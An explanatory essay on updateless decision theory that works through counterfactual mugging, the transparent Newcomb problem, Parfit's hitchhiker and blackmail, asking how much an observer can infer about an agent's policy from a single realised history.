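# Can an updateless policy be observed when part of it concerns situations that never arise?

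## What is an updateless policy, and how does it depend on events that do not happen?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. The usual account describes an updating agent, which first revises its beliefs to reflect what it has observed, then takes the action with the best expected result under those revised beliefs. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, a complete plan that covers every situation it might find itself in, and judges that policy by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. It then follows the policy even where its newer beliefs would favour something else.

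The two kinds of agent mostly behave alike. They differ when somebody acts on a forecast of what the agent would do, because the agent's response to one situation can then determine what it gets in another. Only one of the courses of events that were possible at the start (the branches) actually happens. An outside observer sees how the agent responded to the situations in that branch, the realised history, but may never see the branch that gave the agent its reason for responding that way.

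### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, a stock character in this literature who is perfectly honest and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

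An agent that would hand it over is a payer, and one that would not is a refuser, whatever their reasons. Judged from before the toss, being a payer is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and being a refuser is worth nothing, since no money changes hands on either side of the coin. Judged after the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The $10,000 is now a forgone prize. It belonged to the branch that did not happen, and no payment will bring it back.

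Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Handing over the money changes nothing else in the world. The deal is unique and the agent will never meet Omega again, so it can't gain from a good reputation or a second round. The agent also did not know of the deal before the toss. If it had, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, and then even an updating agent would pay. In a postscript, Nesov addresses readers who believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some world. He asks them to assume that the coin lands tails in nearly all of those worlds, so that the agent cannot take comfort in another version of itself collecting the prize.

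That leaves only the agent's way of reasoning. In the discussion below *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader defended paying by imagining the opposite result. If Omega told you that the coin had landed heads, and that you would have had $10,000 if you had been the sort of person who pays, you would wish you had been. Another reader objected that the agent's situation is different, because the coin has landed, the two results are no longer equally likely, and paying now does not improve one's chances of winning. Both readers calculate correctly, but they disagree about whether to calculate from before or after the result is known, and no further fact about the coin would settle that.

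### The two rules in symbols

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. A policy π assigns the action π(x) to observation x. An agent with n possible observations and k actions available at each has kⁿ possible policies. In counterfactual mugging, only one observation, Omega's request, calls for a choice, so the agent has just two policies, paying or refusing.

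The updateless rule is to choose the policy π* that maximises

Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

and then, on observing x, to do π*(x). The updating rule is to wait for x and then choose the action a that maximises

Σ P(o | x, a) · U(o).

Both sums run over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the value of an outcome to the agent. P(o | π) is the probability of o if the agent follows π, according to the agent's original beliefs. P(o | x, a) is the probability of o once the agent has observed x and does a. So the rules differ in what the agent chooses (a whole policy or a single action) and in the beliefs it uses to choose.

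An updateless agent and an updating agent choose the same actions if the reward after observing x depends only on what the agent does at x, and the policy has no influence on how likely x is. The value of a policy is then a sum with a separate term for each observation, and the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term on its own, as an updating agent does. In counterfactual mugging, the value of a policy is the sum of the payoffs on tails and heads, each weighted 0.5, but the response to tails affects both payoffs. An updating agent that has seen tails drops the heads term because heads did not occur, and that term contained the only reason to pay. An updateless agent keeps the heads term when it chooses its policy, so the policy depends on the payoff in an event that does not happen.

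Soares and Fallenstein hold that policy selection does better than updating whenever the two methods differ. They argue that an agent free to choose any policy can always choose the one that imitates an updating agent, while an updating agent cannot always imitate the best policy. This is correct if "better" means better in expectation from the starting point. It will not persuade someone who compares the agents' money after the coin lands tails, when the agent that refuses to pay has $100 more.

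### Dai's proposal and its correction

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out the first version of updateless decision theory a few months after Nesov's post. Dai pictures the agent as a piece of code, S, that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, and it calls S as a subroutine. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, it considers a list of such programs and has a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible Y, the agent works out how all the programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

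The agent never revises its probabilities in this procedure. Some programs never call S with the input X and do not depend on S's output for X in any other way. These programs contribute the same amount to the sum whatever the agent does, so the agent can ignore them without ruling them out. Programs that contain a prediction of S stay in the sum.

Dai's own model of counterfactual mugging shows the effect, although his Omega asks for the money on heads instead of tails. The agent starts with $100. In the run where Omega asks, an agent that pays ends with nothing, and one that refuses keeps its $100. In the other run, Omega uses a prediction of what S returns when asked, so an agent that would pay ends with $10,100, and one that would refuse still has $100. Paying averages $5,050 and refusing averages $100, and the difference is Nesov's $4,950.

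An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored on accuracy. The best function from past draws to stated probabilities gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. An agent that chooses this function at the outset states 1/2 before the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 before the second. An observer would take it for an ordinary Bayesian agent, one that uses Bayes' rule to revise its probabilities on the evidence.

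The 2009 version judged each output from the prior standpoint, but its flaw was that it still chose one output at a time, for the input actually received. Suppose Omega copies the agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and has each choose A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. The result of choosing A on input 1 depends on what the agent chooses on input 2, and by symmetry copy 1 has no reason to prefer either letter. Both copies may well choose the same letter and get nothing.

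Dai's correction was to have the agent choose the whole input-output mapping at once. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. In the first, the agent computes an expected utility for each output Y given the input X. In the second, which Dai named UDT1.1, it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for every mapping f from inputs to outputs. E is a possible way for all the world programs to run, and M(f, E) is the probability that they run that way if the agent implements f. The agent takes the best mapping, f*, and on receiving X returns f*(X). With the two copies there are four mappings. Two of them give different letters to 1 and 2 and so earn $10 for each copy, and since both copies do the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, they land on the same mapping and get the money. McAllister points out that the calculation does not involve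 the input at all. An agent that remembers f* never has to compute another expected utility; it just looks up the entry. This is the updateless rule of the previous section, with f in place of π.

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about how to read conditionals such as "if the agent follows π". The test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that it would also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because the closed box is already full or empty and taking both always yields $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what they are evidence for. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it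 is full, so that choice is worth $990,000 in expectation, against $11,000 for taking both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adds a third reading, in which the agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor, by modelling the agent, has also worked out. If the function had a different output, the prediction would differ too, so this agent also takes only the closed box.

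Their equations show where observations come in. With V for the value of the outcome, E for expectation, and do(…) for an operation that sets a variable by hand and recalculates only what depends on it, the three kinds of agent maximise:

- evidential: E(V | x, a)
- causal: E(V | do(a), x)
- functional: E(V | do(F(x) = a)), where F is the agent's own decision function.

In the first two, x is a fact the agent has learned and conditions on, whereas in the third it only picks out which entry of the function the agent is setting. Standard agents of the first two kinds therefore refuse Omega once the coin has landed tails.

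Functional and updateless decision theory are closely related. Soares and Fallenstein find two separate ideas in Dai's theory. The first is choosing policies instead of actions. The second is imagining that the agent's algorithm gives a different output wherever it is computed, instead of imagining that one body moves differently. Functional decision theory adopts the second idea. Yudkowsky and Soares print an equation that ranges over actions, but they note that their preferred version ranges over policies, as in the first idea, and they list Dai among their forerunners. That version differs from Dai's theory mainly in how the agent works out what would follow from a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph of dependencies, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to construct one in general, and Dai relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition".

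A decision theory can also use one of the two ideas without the other. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a causal decision theorist that selects policies. It resists ordinary blackmail by someone who will predict its response. But it gives in if the blackmailer makes the prediction from a copy of its code taken before it could change itself, because it believes it cannot affect what that copy does.

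### When the predictor makes mistakes

Nesov's Omega never errs. Let the forecast be right with probability p instead, for payers and refusers alike. A payer then loses $100 on tails and collects $10,000 on heads with probability p. A refuser loses nothing on tails, and on heads collects with probability 1 − p, when the predictor mistakes it for a payer. In dollars, as judged before the toss:

- paying is worth −50 + 5,000p
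- refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p)

Paying has the higher expected value when p is above 0.505. At 99% reliability, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50, while at 50% the values are $2,450 and $2,500. For a cost c and a prize M, the threshold is 1/2 + c/(2M), so when the prize is much larger than the cost, a predictor slightly better than chance is enough. After tails, an updating agent compares −$100 with $0 regardless of p.

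The agent's original beliefs matter as much as the predictor's skill. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a second being, No-mega, who asks for nothing, offers no choice, and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent initially believes it will meet No-mega with probability q and an error-free Omega otherwise. A policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950(1 − q), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000q, so an updateless agent should pay only if q is below about 0.33. This holds even after the agent meets Omega and can rule out No-mega, because an updateless agent does not revise q. Another reader objected that this makes the problem arbitrary, since one can invent a being to reward any conduct. The fair reply in the thread was that an agent has more reason to expect the deal someone describes to it than the same deal plus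 a hidden reward for refusing. But that is a claim about which starting beliefs are sensible, and two agents could differ on it.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

Counterfactual mugging has only two policies. A second problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, has four, and the agent's policy affects what the agent sees. The problem is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would take it and leave the $1,000 in the other box. The agent may see the large box full or empty, and in either case it may take the large box alone or both boxes. If the predictor is 99% reliable, the policies compare as follows.

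| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Chance of seeing it full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| large box only | both | 99% | $990,010 |
| large box only | large box only | 99% | $990,000 |
| both | both | 1% | $11,000 |
| both | large box only | 1% | $10,010 |

An updateless agent picks the first row, so it leaves a visible $1,000 behind when it sees a full box. Causal and evidential decision theorists who see a full box take all the money, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, but they seldom see one. The policies in the first two rows differ only in the response to an empty box. Agents with either policy see an empty box one time in a hundred, so the difference in value is $10.

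Many philosophers find it absurd to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case of the same structure, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to town only if she predicts that it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Many people think the agent should pay once it is safely in town, even though it already has what it wanted, just like the agent looking at a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that intuitions which change with how the story is told deserve little trust, but that is also a reason to distrust the intuition that the agent should pay the driver. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more technical objection. The agent can see the million, but functional decision theory has it reason about what would be in the box if a certain mathematical function had an output that it does not in fact have. Yudkowsky and Soares do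 not explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. The table uses a stipulated 99%, and it is unclear what the numbers would be without a stipulation of that sort.

### The policy and the rule behind it

An observer might want to know an agent's policy or the rule that produced it. The policy is what the agent would do in each situation, such as seeing a full box, seeing an empty box, or being asked for money by Omega. The rule could be the updateless one or the causal one, for example. Knowing the policy is not enough to identify the rule. An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging may be updateless, but it may also be an updating agent that has somehow bound itself to pay, or an agent that gives $100 to anyone who asks.

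Serious decision theories overlap in this way too. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an honest blackmailer who learns whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. An evidential decision theorist pays, because payment would prove that the house is sound. A causal decision theorist refuses, because payment cannot affect the termites. A functional decision theorist also considers how their response affects the blackmailer's prediction, but refuses because this changes only whether he sends the letter, not whether the house has termites. A complete record of how the causal and functional theorists would respond to the letter, including in cases where it is never sent, would therefore not tell them apart.

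The same rule can also produce opposite policies. An updateless agent that initially assigned a 10% chance to meeting No-mega pays Omega, while one that initially assigned a 50% chance refuses. An observer who knew the second agent's whole policy for these encounters, but not its starting beliefs, could easily mistake it for an updating agent.

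## What can one realised history reveal about a policy?

An observer usually has one history to work from, rather than the whole policy. Counterfactual mugging can produce only four histories: the coin lands tails and the agent pays or refuses, or it lands heads and the agent receives the $10,000 or does not.

### The four histories of counterfactual mugging

On tails, an observer can see whether the agent pays. The agent's answer to Omega is its entire policy, so handing over the money shows that its policy is to pay. The observer cannot see what made the payment worthwhile, which for an updateless agent was the prize on heads. A bystander who had not heard about the deal would see someone give away $100 and get nothing in return.

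On heads, the agent does nothing, and the observer sees only whether Omega pays out. The Omega of *Counterfactual Mugging* can "compute the counterfactual truth", so the observer can tell from the payout or its absence whether the agent would have paid on tails.

However the coin lands, the observer can find out whether the agent is a payer, either from what it does on tails or from whether it receives the prize on heads. This partly contradicts the common conclusion that updateless policies are invisible in such cases because part of what matters never happens. But no single history contains both the payment and the prize that would explain it, so the observer has to rely on Omega's description of the deal to connect the two.

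### Counting the policies that remain

Counterfactual mugging is unusually easy because the agent has only one choice to make. An agent with n possible situations and k actions in each has kⁿ deterministic policies, which never pick an action at random. A history that visits m different situations shows the agent's response to those m and leaves the other n − m responses open, so

k^(n−m)

deterministic policies fit everything the agent did. With ten situations and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and a history that visits three of the situations leaves 128. Seeing the agent in the same situation twice does not reduce the number.

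Economists face this problem when they study repeated games, where they call a policy a strategy. Abito and Chen (2021), in *How much can we identify from repeated games?*, remark that an outsider is unlikely to observe a strategy, since it specifies an action after every possible course of play, including those that never occur. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If they play three rounds, a player could face 21 situations (one at the start, four after the first round and sixteen after the second), which makes 2²¹ possible strategies, or about 2.1 million. One play of the game shows the player's choice in only three of these situations, so 2¹⁸ strategies, or 262,144, are consistent with what was observed.

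How much an observer can learn about a policy depends on which situations come up. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the opponent defects once, and defects from then on. Tit-for-tat also answers a defection with a defection, but goes back to cooperating as soon as the opponent does. The two strategies produce the same play against an opponent who always cooperates or one who always defects. An observer can tell them apart only if the opponent defects and then cooperates, with at least one round still to come.

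Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, use versions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger that take the intended action 85% of the time and the other action 15% of the time. No history strictly rules out a strategy of this kind. In the round where the two strategies prescribe different actions, tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 0.85 and grim trigger with probability 0.15, so cooperation favours tit-for-tat by a little under six to one. Engle-Warnick and colleagues model each strategy as a small machine that moves between internal states. A machine with states it can never enter from its starting point behaves exactly like a smaller machine without them. The researchers give the larger machine zero probability and keep the smaller one, which is a sensible convention but not one that any data could have established.

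Observers can also learn more from a single history by assuming something about how the players choose. Abito and Chen assume that each player's strategy is a best response to the other's at every point in the game, and infer what they can about the players' payoffs from the observed play. In their example, the reward for mutual cooperation lies between 0.5 and 2. If the players value each round half as much as the one before and an economist sees them cooperate every time, the reward must be at least 0.73. The economist learns this without learning what either player would have done after a defection. The method helps less with an updateless agent, because it assumes the agent's decision rule, which is one of the things the observer wants to find out.

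### One history of the transparent Newcomb problem

In any one history of the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent sees the large box either full or empty, so its act rules out only two of the four policies. An agent that sees the large box full and leaves the $1,000 behind might or might not have done so if the large box had been empty.

The contents of the large box give the observer a second clue. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the prediction concerns only the agent's response to a full box. An empty box is therefore evidence about that response, even though the agent never saw a full one. A full box provides no such evidence about the response to an empty one, because the predictor had no reason to consider that response. The table assumes that the predictor is 99% reliable and that the observer initially gives even odds to the two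 possible responses to a full box, regardless of how the agent would respond to an empty one.

| What happens | Response the act shows | What the observer can say about the other response |
|---|---|---|
| box full, agent takes it alone | to a full box: large box only | nothing |
| box full, agent takes both | to a full box: both | nothing |
| box empty, agent takes both | to an empty box: both | 99% likely to take both on seeing a full box |
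| box empty, agent takes it alone | to an empty box: large box only | 99% likely to take both on seeing a full box |

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use diagrams that separate a decision, such as taking one box, from the decision rule that produces it. The rule influences the prediction, the prediction determines whether the box is filled, and the agent's decision depends on both the rule and what the agent sees. So the contents of the box and the agent's decision both carry information about the rule, and can carry it about different parts of the rule.

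What an observer can infer depends on whether the predictor forecasts the agent's rule or its actual decision. MacDermott and colleagues also draw a version in which the predictor forecasts the decision. In that version, an agent that would leave the $1,000 beside a full box but take it beside an empty one would make either forecast come true. An observer who saw an empty box therefore could not conclude that the agent would have taken both boxes if the large one had been full, even if the predictor never errs.

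The response to an empty box is harder to observe, and researchers tend to assume it. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, every agent that finds the large box empty takes the $1,000. That cuts the four policies to two, and a single history with a full box then shows which one the agent has. Few would object to the assumption, since $1,000 is better than nothing, but with a 99% reliable predictor, an agent that would leave the money gives up only $10 in expected value. An observer therefore can't safely conclude that an agent would take the $1,000 just because it seems to be doing well.

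### How much a prize proves

With a predictor who makes mistakes, the prize in counterfactual mugging becomes a matter of degree. Suppose the observer thinks payers and refusers equally likely, and Omega forecasts each kind correctly with probability 0.9. The coin lands heads. A payer receives the prize with probability 0.9 and a refuser receives it by mistake with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule,

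P(payer | prize) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P(payer | no prize) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.

The observer has moved from even odds to nine to one that the agent is a payer, although the agent did nothing. The result depends on the starting odds. If the observer believes that only one agent in ten is a payer, a prize raises the probability to 0.5, and no prize lowers it to about 0.012. On tails, an observer who sees the agent pay knows that it is a payer, whatever the starting odds were.

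This calculation depends on how far the observer trusts the predictor, and it requires the figure of 0.9 to hold for payers and refusers separately. The statistician Radford Neal builds this requirement into his definition of Newcomb's problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), where a predictor is equally reliable for both kinds of chooser, as judged by an outside observer from facts such as past frequencies. He contrasts this with Levi's 1975 reading, which only requires the predictor to be right most of the time overall. The difference is large if one kind of chooser is rare. If nine agents in ten are refusers and Omega always predicts refusal, Omega is right 90% of the time but never pays anyone, so the observer learns nothing from the absence of a prize.

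It is also unclear how an observer of counterfactual mugging would learn Omega's error rate. In Newcomb's problem, each round yields both a forecast and a choice, which an observer can compare. In counterfactual mugging, heads yields a forecast but no choice to check it against. Tails yields a choice, but Omega asks every agent for the money, so nothing visible depends on the forecast. If Omega recorded a forecast on tails before asking, an observer could estimate the error rate from enough of these rounds, but would then have to assume that Omega forecasts equally well on heads. That assumption is plausible if Omega makes the forecast before tossing the coin, but nobody can check it directly.

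What a prize reveals also depends on what the observer already knows. Neal argues that a good but imperfect predictor could exist today, using statistical patterns in a person's history, such as their age or their grades in certain courses. A prize from such a predictor shows that the agent resembles people who pay. An observer who already had the same records and knew how the predictor used them could have worked out the forecast beforehand, and would learn nothing more from the prize.

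Finally, the observer has to believe that Omega follows the stated terms. Let t be the observer's probability that Omega does, and suppose that otherwise Omega gives the prize to half of all agents at random. If payers and refusers are equally likely, an agent who receives the prize is a payer with probability 0.5 + 0.4t. This is 0.9 as before when t = 1, and 0.7 when t = 0.5. When t = 0, it stays at 0.5, so the prize is no evidence about the agent's policy.

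### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Counterfactual mugging gives the observer either an act or a prize. Chris Leong and a LessWrong user known as Cousin_it independently devised a symmetrical problem that gives both. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. The problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma between the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails, since each one's payment benefits only the other. If Omega never errs, the four policies have these results:

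| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

The four amounts in each column are different, so an observer who knows how the coin landed and how much money the agent gained or lost can work out the whole policy from one history. If the coin lands heads and the agent pays, the payment shows the agent's response to heads but leaves two policies possible. Whether the agent receives the prize shows which of the two it follows.

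Errorless forecasts change the earlier count. With two actions per situation, if a history includes m of the n situations and also reveals r errorless forecasts, each about a different situation outside that history, 2^(n−m−r) policies remain possible. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, n is 2 and m and r are both 1, so one policy remains. Forecasts that are only 90% reliable shift the odds among policies but do not eliminate any, as in the previous example.

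The symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging was devised as an argument for paying in the original, where an updateless agent ends up richer only if the coin lands heads. LessWrong's reference entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* reports that in the symmetrical version an updateless agent gets $9,900 and an updating agent gets nothing, whichever way the coin lands. The updating agent therefore does worse in both possible histories.

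Participants in the forum's discussions disagree about whether this supports the updateless rule because they disagree about how the agent's two responses are related. Some consider the responses linked. The agent reasons the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails, and neither result gives it grounds to answer differently, so if it pays on heads it can be confident that it would have paid on tails. They compare the problem to a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, in which putting the copies in rooms of different colours would not lead them to choose differently. On this view, the agent gets $10,000 in the actual branch by paying. An updating agent could pay for that reason without caring about any other branch, and it could still refuse in counterfactual mugging, where paying on tails earns it nothing.

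Others consider the responses independent. Heads and tails are different observations, a policy has a separate entry for each, and the agents in the middle rows of the table are possible. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent that profits most is one that refuses now and would have paid on tails. An agent that treats its response to tails as already fixed will always find that refusing saves it $100. It would reason the same way on tails, so it gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. It can avoid this only by evaluating its two responses together, as an updateless agent does.

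One proposal for weakening the link between paying on heads and paying on tails is to have Omega ask for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. The difference could matter to the agent, so paying on heads no longer implies paying on tails. Paying on both sides is still the best policy, worth $9,850 on average, compared with $4,950 for paying only on heads and $4,900 for paying only on tails. This variant seems a fairer test of whether an agent evaluates whole policies, but it doesn't remove the link entirely, because an agent that gives up $200 would probably have given up $100 too.

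This dispute affects what an observer can infer, because a link between the responses makes one evidence about the other. Suppose the agent pays on heads and the observer thinks there is a 95% chance that it would respond the same way on tails. For this observer, the payment makes it 95% likely that the agent would have paid on tails. If a 90% reliable Omega awards the prize, the probability rises to about 99%, and if there is no prize it falls only to 68%. An observer who considers the responses independent, and gives even odds to each possible response on tails, learns nothing about tails from the payment. For that observer, the prize raises the probability to 90% and its absence lowers it to 10%. Two reasonable people could therefore see the agent pay and get no prize, yet disagree about what it would have done on tails.

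Leong later changed the stakes in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). Omega asks the agent for $1 and does $1 million of damage to it if it would have refused had the coin landed the other way. Omega writes down its forecast of that choice and seals it in an envelope before explaining the deal, and opens the envelope only after the agent has decided. An observer could then read the forecast instead of inferring it from what Omega does next.

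One reader replied that he would refuse, because the version of him that Omega would punish does not exist. Another answered that the first reader had just told everyone what he would have done if the coin had landed the other way. His reason for refusing did not mention how the coin had landed, so it applied equally to both outcomes, and Omega would predict a refusal and inflict the damage. This answer is persuasive as long as the first reader really would act on the reason he gave. Acts alone cannot reveal a person's choice on both sides of the coin, because what someone does on heads does not show what they would have done on tails.

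Another reader objected that under the new stakes Omega is extorting money from the agent, whereas in the original version Omega was offering a bribe. Some agents might pay in response to offers but refuse all threats, so that nobody has a reason to threaten them. Leong answered by stipulating that nobody will ever find out and that the agent can't discourage Omega, who will never do anything like this again. But an observer who sees the agent refuse doesn't know whether it accepted those stipulations.

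### Payers who are not updateless

People can become payers for many different reasons, and a payment alone doesn't reveal which reasons led to it. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader described a lottery that sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets are left, and you are not at home, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Someone replied that you would still owe him the money, and another reader thought the case exactly analogous to Omega's.

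Others pointed out that you might repay Bob to preserve your friendship, or so that he would do you such favours again. One also asked whether Bob would have kept the winnings from a friend who would not have repaid him. If he would have handed them over regardless, the forgone prize never depended on your willingness to pay, and the case for repaying him has nothing to do with updatelessness. But in all of these cases, an observer would see only a person handing over $100 after losing a bet.

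Habit can also lead an agent to pay. One reader liked the idea of being "the sort of person" who pays, but wondered how much of its appeal came from the human tendency to form habits. Somebody who always keeps their side of a bargain may pay Omega without considering what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Others may pay because of a mistaken belief. They might expect Omega to come back with another offer, although Nesov rules this out, or misunderstand the terms and think that the $10,000 is still to come. An agent might also pay because it suspects that it is a simulation Omega is running to make the forecast.

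Suppose that 50 people in a thousand are updateless and all of them pay, while one in five of the remaining 950 pays for some other reason. Then 50 of the 240 payers are updateless, so an observer who sees someone pay should put the chance that the payer is updateless at about 21%. Seeing someone receive the prize on heads cannot raise that chance above 21%, since Omega rewards anyone who would have paid, whatever their reason.

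Refusals are just as ambiguous, because an updateless agent that did not believe the offer would also refuse, and an observer might mistake it for an updating one. In the discussion, one reader posted Omega's speech as though addressing everyone there, and another answered that they did not believe it. A third described Omega demanding fifteen murders, and someone replied that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer.

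If an updateless agent believes the offer, it pays the $100 because of the forgone prize, and it would refuse if that prize were small enough. A generous person, or someone acting from habit, might pay even then. But each history contains only one prize, so an observer who sees the agent pay cannot tell whether it would have refused for a smaller prize.

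## Why do some policies prevent the situations that would reveal them?

A situation can fail to arise by chance. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands tails half the time for payers and refusers alike, so Omega asks both for money equally often. If 500 of 1,000 agents are refusers, Omega will ask about 250 refusers and 250 payers. An observer who watches only these encounters will see about half of those asked refuse, which matches the proportion in the whole group.

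A situation can also fail to arise because of what the agent would do in it. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if she predicts that the agent would see it and still leave the $1,000 in the other box. If she makes no mistakes, an agent that would take both boxes never sees the million. The agent's policy still includes that response to a full box, and it costs the agent $1 million, but nobody ever sees the agent carry it out.

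The two cases differ in P(x | π), the probability that an agent with policy π meets situation x. Every policy has a 0.5 probability of meeting Omega's request. With a predictor of reliability p, the probability of seeing a full box is p for an agent that would leave the $1,000 and 1 − p for one that would take it. An observer who waits for full boxes therefore gets a sample biased towards agents that leave the $1,000.

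### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose 1,000 agents face the transparent Newcomb problem, half of them would take both boxes if they saw a full one, and the predictor is 99% reliable for each kind of agent.

| Response to a full box | Agents | See a full box | See an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| take both | 500 | 5 | 495 |

An observer who records only what happens at full boxes sees 500 agents, of whom 5 (1%) take both boxes, although half the population would do so at a full box. Even if 99% of the population would take both, only half of the agents observed at full boxes would do so.

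An observer who knows about the selection can correct for it. The predictor's screening divides the odds of taking both boxes by p/(1 − p), which is 99 here, so the observer multiplies the observed odds of 5 to 495 by 99 and gets even odds, or half the population. But this estimate depends on only five agents. If 2 or 8 of the 500 had taken both boxes, the same correction would give 28% or 62%. The estimate is also sensitive to the predictor's reliability. An observer who put it at 98% would conclude that only a third of the population would take both.

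Counting the empty boxes gives a better estimate. If the observer knows that 1,000 agents took part and that 500 of them found the box empty, the estimate is one half whether the predictor is 98% or 99% reliable. An observer who sees only the full boxes doesn't have this count, and so can't correct the estimate.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker screens people in the same way. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, she asks the agent to promise to pay the $1,000, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential decision theorists who know they would see no reason to pay once safe cannot honestly promise, so she usually leaves them behind.

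Suppose 1,000 hitchhikers stranded in the desert promise to pay a driver for rescuing them, and half are lying. If the driver judges both honest and dishonest promises with 99% accuracy, she rescues 495 people who pay and 5 who do not. She leaves the other 495 liars in the desert, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "stacked high with the corpses of such agents." Someone standing by the cash machine would conclude that almost everybody keeps a promise to a person who saved their life, because most of the people who would refuse to pay never get there.

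A lie detector, however, tests what people believe they will do, and they can be wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 500 who would not pay sincerely expect to. The driver then brings in 99 of them, along with 4 of the 400 liars and the 495 payers. Of the 598 people who reach town, 103 refuse to pay, or about 17%. How well a policy stays hidden therefore depends on whether the screener can examine the policy itself or only the agent's belief about it.

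### Blackmail

An updateless agent would choose a policy that brings about situations that are good for it, such as a full box or a ride into town, so observers see how it acts in them. Blackmail is bad for the agent, so the policy it would choose prevents blackmail, and observers don't see how it would have responded.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she can't stop it herself. She therefore starts it and sends the blackmail letter only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Causal and evidential decision theorists pay when the letter arrives, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A functional decision theorist would refuse, so a perfect predictor never sends them the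 letter, and the only responses observers see are payments.

If the blackmailer sometimes mistakes refusers for payers, observers will see a few refusals. Suppose she always targets payers and targets refusers by mistake with probability e. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and one of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900. (They also give 0.011% as a rate at which a functional decision theorist would pay, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.) Among 500 payers and 500 refusers, a blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09% would send letters to all the payers and, on average, to 0.45 refusers.

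More generally, refusing is the better policy only if the error rate is below the demand divided by the damage. An updateless agent that cares only about money will therefore adopt a policy of refusing only if it expects to refuse very rarely. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a demand for $1 from someone who could otherwise ruin you. If ruin is again worth $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if refusers can expect fewer than one letter per million opportunities.

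An observer also learns much less from the absence of a letter than from an empty box. An empty box shows that a predictor considered the agent and made a forecast. A person who has never received a blackmail letter may be a refuser, or may have no secrets, or no enemies who know them. If the observer starts with even odds that someone is a refuser, and thinks that one person in a hundred has attracted a blackmailer whose predictions are never wrong, the lack of a letter raises the probability from 50% to only about 50.3%.

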